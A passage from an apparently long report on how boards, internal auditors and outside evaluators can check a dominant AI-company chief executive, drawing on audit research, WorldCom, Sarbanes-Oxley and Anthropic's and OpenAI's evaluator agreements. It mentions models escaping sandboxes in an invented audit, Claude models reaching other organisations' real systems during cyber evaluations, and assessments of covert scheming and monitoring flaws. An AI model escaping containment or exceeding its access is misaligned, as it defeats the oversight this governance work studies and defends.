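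Schuett's third limit is capture by senior management, which often finds informal ways to influence a formally independent unit. This is the most serious limit for a company with a dominant chief executive. Directors who doubt management's reports may stop asking questions once an auditor confirms them, so a board can be worse off with a captured unit than with none. Schuett therefore also wants outside evaluators, and expects that governments will eventually need to regulate these companies rather than rely on voluntary action.

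### What the unit audits

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices. It begins with scope, distinguishing audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance.

A model audit checks, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do and whether its filters withstand attacks. It directly examines the source of the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as attackers find new methods.

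A system audit covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use many of the methods of computer security, and the results stay valid longer because these systems change more slowly than models do. The audit shows whether the company would notice an attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. At OpenAI, a system audit before July 2026 might have tested whether agents in a cyber evaluation were in fact isolated from one another.

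In a governance audit, auditors check who made each decision, what they knew, and whether they had the authority. This kind of audit costs the least and disrupts engineers the least, since auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents. But they can miss technical problems when the paperwork is good. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and procedures for incidents, but it failed to fix a known software flaw that attackers exploited in 2017.

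If a company's main worry is that one executive controls too much, governance audits should come first, because they cover overrides and objections. The auditors should still take technical samples, or they will have to trust documents the executive's staff wrote. The board should approve the audit plan, because an executive who approves it can leave a department out of it without refusing the auditors anything.

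### What the auditors can see

Auditors give "reasonable assurance" when they have enough evidence to support a firm conclusion and "limited assurance" when they don't. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

| Information | Examples | What the auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | They cannot plan audits or tell who is responsible |
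| Procedural | Written procedures, evaluation methods, system documents | They can compare a control only with broad policy, not with its detailed design |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | They cannot tell whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, full test results, model weights | They cannot check a model directly, and can barely check the systems around it |

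A company has little reason to withhold structural information from its auditors. Technical information is riskier to share, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can run it without the company's safeguards. Most auditors don't need the weights, so the company can let generalists read policies and minutes while a few technical auditors examine sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed computing environment from which they cannot copy anything. It can also log the technical auditors' sessions and limit how long they have access.

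An executive may refuse access because of a real security risk or because the logs would be embarrassing, and the auditor often can't tell which. Either way, she can give limited assurance and tell the board committee what she could not see and who refused.

### Who does the work, and how often

A company can employ its own auditors, contract the work to an outside firm, or split it between them. Internal auditors know the systems well, can track fixes over several years, and keep confidential information inside the company. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially, and an auditor who recently worked on the safety team might have to audit a control she designed. Banks use a cooling-off period to prevent this.

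An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies, but it knows less about how the AI company works, needs access to more secrets, and may be selling the same client other services. Under the shared model, a chief auditor inside the company plans the work and brings in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues find this the most flexible. It takes more coordination, but the most sensitive material can stay with the company's own auditors. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo contracted out its internal audit in 2018, later moved to a shared model, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

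None of these options makes the audit independent if the chief executive chooses the auditors. Replacing a contractor when the contract ends is easier and attracts less publicity than dismissing a senior employee.

As for timing, companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. An annual audit is manageable and suits governance, which changes slowly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three could come out between annual audits. They discuss faster options:

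- Audits every three or six months keep the findings current, but each takes weeks of the engineers' time. They make most sense after a serious incident.
- Unscheduled reviews can give a limited answer on an urgent question within six to eight weeks.
- Continuous auditing uses software to check records as they arrive. It finds problems fastest and interrupts people least, but it is expensive to build, and someone has to audit the software.

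A sensible combination is a yearly governance audit, automatic checks on release records, and the power to start a review without management's permission. The unit can also revise its audit plan every quarter, which takes little besides the chief auditor's time.

### One audit from start to finish

In this invented example, a company used 40 new or updated models last year, including those available only to its staff. The chief auditor gets the list of models from the servers that run them, because the release committee's files would leave out any model that nobody submitted for approval.

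She has time to examine five of the 40 releases. If eight of the 40 broke the rules, five chosen at random would include at least one of those eight about 69% of the time. If only two broke the rules, the chance falls to about 24%. A small random sample is therefore much more likely to catch common failures than rare ones. She chooses three releases because they look risky and two at random, and has the logs preserved before she tells anyone which releases she picked.

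For each release, the auditors compare the evaluation report with the machine logs to see whether the report includes every test. They also compare the digital fingerprints of the tested model and the model in service. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditors check who signed the approval, when, and whether that person had opened the evaluation report. They ask the evaluators whether anyone objected and trace what happened to each objection.

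| Release | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A, a chatbot | No exceptions |
| B, a coding model | The report lists 50 sandbox runs, but the logs show 150 |
| C, a research assistant | The model in service differs from the one that the evaluators tested |
| D, an internal agent | Staff used it for nine days before anyone approved it |
| E, a cyber-defence model | An evaluator's objection never reached the board committee, as policy required |

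An exception is a departure from the rules, and it may have an innocent explanation. For release B, the head of evaluation says that a software fault spoiled the earlier runs. The auditors confirm this for the first 50 runs, but the next 50 were valid, and the model escaped twice in them. The company should have reported two escapes in 100 valid runs, but it reported none in 50. For release C, an engineer fixed a bug after the tests without knowing that the change required a new evaluation.

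The objection to release E got no further than the chief executive's office, where an assistant had marked it as resolved. The evaluator says nobody had resolved it. Because the finding concerns the chief executive's staff, the chief auditor takes it to the chair of the board committee before showing management a draft.

Managers may correct factual mistakes in the draft and add a reply, but they may not change the findings or ratings. The final report goes to the board committee and to management on the same day. The entry for release B reads:

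- Rating: high.
- Finding: the evaluation report left out 50 valid runs, in which the model escaped twice.
- Effect: the person who approved the release believed that the model had met the company's standard.
- Repair: the company's software will copy every run from the logs into the report.
- Management's reply: agreed.
- Owner and date: head of evaluation, 31 March.

The auditors chose three of the five releases because of their risk, so the report does not give 80% as the share of the company's releases that broke the rules.

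In April the auditors return to test the repairs themselves. They run a sandbox test that is bound to fail and confirm that it appears in the next report. They try to deploy a harmless altered copy of a model, and the system blocks it. The company has locked unapproved models to prevent a repeat of release D, but the auditors discover that six engineers share a password that opens the lock. They leave that finding open and tell the committee. They also send a test objection to see whether it arrives.

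Internal audits take substantial work. In a sample audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 working days to audit one company's cyber evaluations and 80 to audit its incident response.

### Auditors whom executives told to drop findings

The chief auditor in this example could finish because nobody stopped her. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a former partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, studied how often executives try to stop auditors. They held 23 interviews and a focus group, then surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America. According to Journal of Accountancy's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015), 55% said someone had told them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said someone had told them to stay away from high-risk areas.

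In addition, 32% said they had been sent to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. An executive at an AI company could use auditors this way against an evaluator who had objected to a release, perhaps by ordering a review of how she handled confidential files.

Executives rarely need to make threats to obstruct an auditor. Miller describes one head of audit who reported a problem to the board against an executive's wishes and was then shut out of important meetings. In another company, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present hers. A third company's chief executive refused to meet the auditor at all because a lawyer had advised him to avoid learning about the problem.

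A survey about political pressure probably attracts people who have experienced it, so 55% may be too high. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* draws on the profession's much larger 2015 global survey, which also covered the Three Lines Model, and reports that 23% of about 10,000 internal auditors said someone had told them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding. Another 11% preferred not to answer. The share among heads of audit was 29%. These surveys record only the auditors' side, and some of the reported pressure may have been honest disagreement about the facts.

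Among heads of audit who had experienced pressure, 38% said it came from the chief executive, 25% from operations managers and 24% from the finance chief. But 12% named the board and 6% the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting and audits. Reporting directly to the board doesn't protect auditors when the directors themselves want a finding suppressed. Rittenberg also mentions audit committees that did not want to hear bad news, or that were formally independent but dominated by the chief executive or the chair.

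### An experiment with reporting lines

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud in cases where that risk varied. Some auditors were to report to the audit committee and others to management. Surprisingly, those who reported to the audit committee gave lower risk ratings than those who reported to management.

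The auditors also said they felt more personally threatened by having to report a high risk to the committee than to management. One plausible reason is that an alarming report to directors has larger consequences. The committee may demand an investigation, management may blame the auditor for it, and she will look foolish if it finds nothing. With a manager, the auditor can first raise the risk in a quiet conversation and withdraw the warning if she is wrong.

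Norman and colleagues also tested whether it helped to have auditors rate the components of fraud risk separately, instead of giving one overall judgement. This did not bring the benefits they expected, so a more detailed form is unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiment suggests that a new reporting line changes what auditors are willing to write, although the cases were hypothetical and the auditors' real careers were not at stake. It does not show that reporting to management is safer, since a manager can ignore a frank warning. An AI company could reduce the reporting line's effect by having auditors record their first ratings before they know who will read them. The committee could also make uncertain warnings routine, for example by hearing at every meeting about risks the auditors have not yet confirmed, and by never holding a reasonable false alarm against anyone.

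### How WorldCom's auditors found the fraud

WorldCom was one of the largest American telephone companies. Its biggest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to use their networks. A company normally subtracts such fees from its profit in full that year. In 2001 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had his staff record some of them as investments, whose cost a company can spread over many years. Spreading a $100 million cost over ten years takes only $10 million off the first year's profit.

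Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan on day-to-day matters. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, stresses that her unit also reported to the board's audit committee. Despite that line to the board, for years the auditors worked mainly on efficiency and cost savings and left the financial accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

In early 2002 a manager complained to Cooper about how Sullivan's department had treated a $400 million reserve. When she pursued this, Sullivan told her to stay out of it. In late May her team began to audit the company's spending on equipment, earlier than planned and without telling Sullivan the full reason. Gene Morse, an auditor who could search the accounting system himself, found $500 million of supposed computer spending with no paperwork. The team worked at night to avoid attention, and Morse copied the data onto discs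 in case somebody destroyed the originals. By early June they had found about $2 billion of doubtful entries.

On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She refused, and the next day she and a colleague, Glyn Smith, took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee. They also questioned the controller, David Myers, who admitted that he had no support for the entries. The board dismissed Sullivan, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of costs. The company later acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion from 1999 to early 2002, according to a regulator's complaint that BTW Media summarises.

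Cooper's team shows that determined auditors can expose the executive they report to, but several things helped them. Chief executive Bernard Ebbers, whom investigators blamed for the pressure behind the fraud, had resigned in April. Arthur Andersen faced criminal charges over another client, Enron, and WorldCom had just replaced it with KPMG, which had never approved the accounts and so had no past decision to defend. Morse could also get the data without asking Sullivan's department.

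The fraud had also lasted about three years by then. One investigation found that staff could make entries worth hundreds of millions of dollars based on an email or a spoken instruction from a senior manager (Accountancy Age, 2003). The bankruptcy examiner, Richard Thornburgh, said the audit committee had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounts (eWeek). He also described a "remarkable concentration of power and authority in one man", Ebbers (Light Reading, *Reports*). Nobody can know whether Cooper would have found the fraud sooner if she had reported only to the committee, but she would not have had to hide an audit from her own superior.

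Morse's access to the data may be the easiest part for an AI company to copy. If auditors can read the evaluation logs and release records directly, they don't have to ask for them and risk revealing what they suspect.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, within weeks of WorldCom's announcement. The Act requires a listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. The committee chooses, pays and oversees the outside auditor, which may not also do the company's internal audit. It must also give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and management must assess the company's financial controls every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also assess those controls.

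The Act did much less for internal auditors. It does not require a company to have any, although the New York Stock Exchange soon required them at the companies it lists. It also does not stop a finance chief from managing them. In 2015, according to Rittenberg, 80% of North American heads of audit formally reported to the board or its audit committee. But 36% still reported to the finance chief on day-to-day matters, as Cooper had at WorldCom in 2002, and management reviewed the performance of 61% of audit heads.

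The Act also concerns financial reporting. A listed AI company can meet all these requirements while nobody audits its safety tests.

Researchers have struggled to isolate the Act's effects, because companies, regulators and investors all became more careful after the scandals. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. The direct costs were substantial, especially for small companies, but declined over time.

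Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay the assessment of their controls, so Peter Iliev (2010) was able to make a better comparison, between companies on either side of that limit. Those that had to comply reported their profits more cautiously, which was the purpose of the rule. But compliance also reduced the market value of small companies, which suggests that investors thought it cost more than it was worth to them. People outside the company may still have benefited.

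Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives manipulated the accounts less but more often changed the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The timing does not prove that the Act caused the shift, but AI companies could see something similar. If auditors examine only the evaluation reports, an executive under pressure may find ways to keep a model out of evaluation instead of altering the reports.

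## Giving outside evaluators access and the right to publish

Even a chief executive who can dismiss every overseer inside a company, including the auditors, cannot dismiss an outside evaluator, whose own employer sets her pay and decides whether she keeps her job. If she has worked at several AI companies, she may also recognise a weak test that the company's own staff regard as normal. But the company decides whether to give her access and on what terms, and those terms can restore much of the chief executive's control over her.

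### What an outsider adds

Outside evaluators can publish their findings, which then reach directors, regulators and customers on the same day. If a finding stays internal, an executive may be able to stop it from reaching the board.

Preparing for an outside reader can also improve the company's own work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. In August, after Anthropic had published those results, staff assembling transcripts requested by METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The staff might have found the fourth incident later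 without METR's request.

### How a company can control the evaluator

The company's first means of control is choosing the evaluator, which works even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators have chances of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of finding a certain flaw. If the company picked one at random, it would learn of the flaw half the time. If it always hired the one least likely to find the flaw, that would fall to 20%. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both choose their own reviewers.

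The second issue is payment. Most evaluators are small non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work and how they would support themselves (interview in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A company can also offer far more than a fee. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a research lab that now assesses its models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but other labs might hope for a similar offer.

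A company can also control the scope of the work and the evaluator's access. It might let her examine one model thoroughly and never mention a more dangerous one. She could then publish everything she found without anyone learning about the second model.

If evaluators cannot disclose that a company redacted their summary, readers cannot tell whether it removed the main findings. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but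 the evaluators had not checked the patches.

The last way a company can influence an evaluator, even without making threats, is by deciding whether to renew its work. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit evaluator, more access and wider publication rights after its current review. This is a reasonable way to build trust, but it also means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide how much more work SecureBio can do there.

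### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic as a first step. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". Reuters reported in October that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, a person familiar with them said.

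On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three levels:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face.

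Six METR employees have office space and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae reports. The six are not allowed to see customer data or legally privileged material.

Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, or internal design. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share the design, after internal approval, when the question justifies it. The six evaluators work under enforceable agreements and separately from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

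Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. For controlling an executive, the freedom to publish findings about company practices matters most. If a chief executive ignored an evaluator's objection or cut a test short, METR could publish that even if the model turned out to be safe.

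Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a model is only pretending to be aligned. Independence means owning no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. Access must extend to training and safeguards. Anthropic's first level does not meet the last requirement, freedom to publish, because SecureBio needs permission to publish.

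The team's size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If each of the six read 200 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would get through 300,000, or about 0.06% of the 481 million transcripts.

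Evaluators therefore have to rely on AI for much of the reading. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

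### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). thezvi quotes the terms, which differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
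- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.
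- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

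Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it doesn't have those logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company block publication of anything an employee reports that Apollo cannot establish independently.

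OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees therefore cannot quietly report problems to the assessors.

Critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise"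 that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

The most important objection is that the assessments are too narrow. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four examine models, tests or safeguards, so an assessor could do any of them very well without learning that an executive had overruled an evaluator.

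OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, ITPro reports. That may well be true, because the Accord's third layer calls only for an independent assessment of controls and doesn't specify access like an employee's.

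OpenAI fairly says that nobody has settled how such assessments should work, but that cannot fully explain its narrower terms, because Anthropic had announced broader ones a month earlier.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Particular models, training runs, tests and safeguards |
| Internal systems | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Materials selected for each assessment, without Slack |
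| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce speak to people OpenAI has approved |
| Company may withhold | Customer data, privileged material and usually model architecture | From Apollo, anything that raises technical, security or intellectual-property problems |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; for Apollo, attestations; for Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |
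| Right to discuss redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better for an evaluator, but only METR has them. Apollo seems to have a stronger right to publish its work with OpenAI than SecureBio has to publish its work with Anthropic.

### What METR's reviews found

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had this access. For METR's first review, in October 2025, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

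In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. One covered Anthropic's version of 11 February, and the other covered a revised version of 3 March. METR also described the differences between them, so readers could see what had changed during the review.

METR's harshest review, in May, examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely.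 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not made public, and that METR had not judged whether withholding it was appropriate.

The terms of a review can be much worse than its outcome. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, although it had little reason to use those powers on a lightweight review.

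In the next review, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would increase the danger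 by showing other developers how to speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said METR's assessment was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators.

McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction was needed for safety. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without publishing the redacted material.

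On the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and said the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

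Anthropic revised the sabotage report during this period, and METR expected it to revise the February risk report as well. In its August report, Anthropic listed changes to its threshold for automated research, its redaction rules and how it has its reports reviewed. These changes match several of METR's concerns, but the timing alone doesn't prove that METR caused them. In November McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of the acceleration and new safety measures.

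Evidence that a review changed a decision about a model is much harder to find. Amodei announced his delay less than four weeks after METR's November findings, but he said no specific safety concern had prompted it.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. It reasons that a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners have to work inside the bank to catch up.

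The comparison between outside evaluators and resident bank examiners holds for access but not for authority. In the United States, a resident examiner works for a public body such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The bank doesn't choose her, cannot limit her questions by contract and cannot remove her. The OCC gets most of its money from fees it charges banks, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold them after a harsh report. An AI company could likewise pay for its own evaluation without controlling the evaluator, if somebody else set the fee and appointed the evaluator.

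Bank examiners can also order a bank to fix a problem, while METR can only publish its findings. Being able to publish is METR's one advantage over the examiners, because bank examinations are normally confidential.

Even examiners with legal powers miss problems. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost more than $6 billion on trades run from its London office. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left information about those trades out of its reports to the OCC. Six METR employees with no legal power to demand documents are in a weaker position. Examiners can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

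Public examiners answer to political appointees, who can restrain them. In 2025, American regulators postponed, reduced or cancelled some bank examinations, mostly on secondary subjects such as reputational risk, according to Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025). They also began to set narrower scopes for examinations at the outset, including some on critical subjects. A bank's chief executive can lobby for such changes but has to persuade a public official to make them, whereas Anthropic's chief executive can simply let METR's agreement lapse.

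## Making a board able to resist the chief executive

If a chief executive lets an outside evaluator's contract lapse or ignores an auditor, the company's directors can reverse the decision and, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive. Protected reporting lines, audit units and vetoes all depend on directors who are willing to do this. Stock exchanges try to get such directors onto boards by requiring independence, which roughly means that a director doesn't work for the company or do significant business with it. But a director can meet that definition and still owe her seat to the chief executive.

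### Directors who joined after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied large and medium-sized American listed companies from 1996 to 2010. It called a director "co-opted" if she joined the board after the chief executive took office. If six of a board's ten directors joined under the current chief executive, its co-option is 60%, even if all six count as independent. In the average company, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

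The main test was whether boards dismissed chief executives whose companies' shares did badly. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and treated a departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal. When the share of co-opted directors rose from its average of 47% to about 79%, the link between poor returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. When every director was co-opted, the link nearly disappeared. The study also estimates that a chief executive with a fully co-opted board earned about 25% more than one with no co-opted directors, and that this higher pay was not tied more closely to performance.

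The share of formally independent directors explained very little, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive seemed to be stronger monitors. This makes sense because they had often hired him and owed him nothing.

A chief executive can survive a dismissal vote even if most directors are not loyal to him. Suppose a board has nine members, including the chief executive, and needs five votes to dismiss him. He and any directors loyal to him vote against dismissal. Each of the others independently has an 80% chance of supporting a dismissal that is justified.

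| Loyal directors, besides the chief executive | Chance that the board dismisses him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, and real directors influence one another, but the example shows why three loyal directors out of nine can be enough to protect a chief executive in most cases. Removing him then requires all five of the others to agree, so any one of them can keep him in office by refusing.

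Coles and colleagues used a 2002 rule change to better test cause and effect. After the accounting scandals, the American stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who all counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. The reform was meant to strengthen boards, but it therefore increased co-option. The effects on dismissal and pay were in the same direction as before, though the statistical evidence on dismissal was weaker. An apparent effect on investment was no longer statistically significant.

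The number of co-opted directors has kept rising since then, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025). The post links these directors to rules that make a company harder to take over. Such rules also protect a chief executive from a buyer who would replace him.

### Executives whom the chief executive promoted

Directors learn much of what they know from senior executives, so it also matters who appointed those executives. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, examined 2,736 companies between 1996 and 2006 and found 309 cases of alleged fraud that named the chief executive. For each company and year, they calculated the share of directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure, and the same share for the four most senior executives below him. Where these shares were higher, fraud was more likely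 to occur and less likely to be detected. Detection also took longer, and the chief executive was less likely to lose his job afterwards.

Nobody can count undetected frauds. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 companies with few such appointees commit fraud and half of those are caught, so there are 25 known cases. Among 1,000 companies with many such appointees, 80 commit fraud but only 30% of those are caught, so there are 24. Someone counting only known cases would conclude that the appointees made no difference. Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of detection, so their results depend partly on the model's assumptions.

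Ties to the chief executive through a shared university, past employer or club had no significant effect on fraud. One possible explanation is that people feel more loyalty to someone who gave them a job than to a former classmate. If so, an AI company should worry more about who promoted its head of safety than about whether she is an old friend of the chief executive.

In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), an earlier summary of the work, Khanna, Kim and Lu reported also using events such as the deaths of executives and directors, which change who holds a post for reasons unrelated to fraud. The link between CEO connectedness and fraud remained, and of the usual checks on management, only an independent audit committee helped to offset it.

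### Expert committees under powerful chief executives

Formal independence may not be enough for an audit committee to resist the chief executive. In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) studied companies whose audit committee members were all formally independent. They therefore tested whether financial expertise on the committee made weaknesses in the company's internal controls less likely, and whether that effect depended on the chief executive's power, which they measured with an index of ten characteristics.

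When the chief executive had little power, companies with more expertise on the committee had fewer such weaknesses. This advantage shrank steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and eventually disappeared. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive made more money from trading the company's shares.

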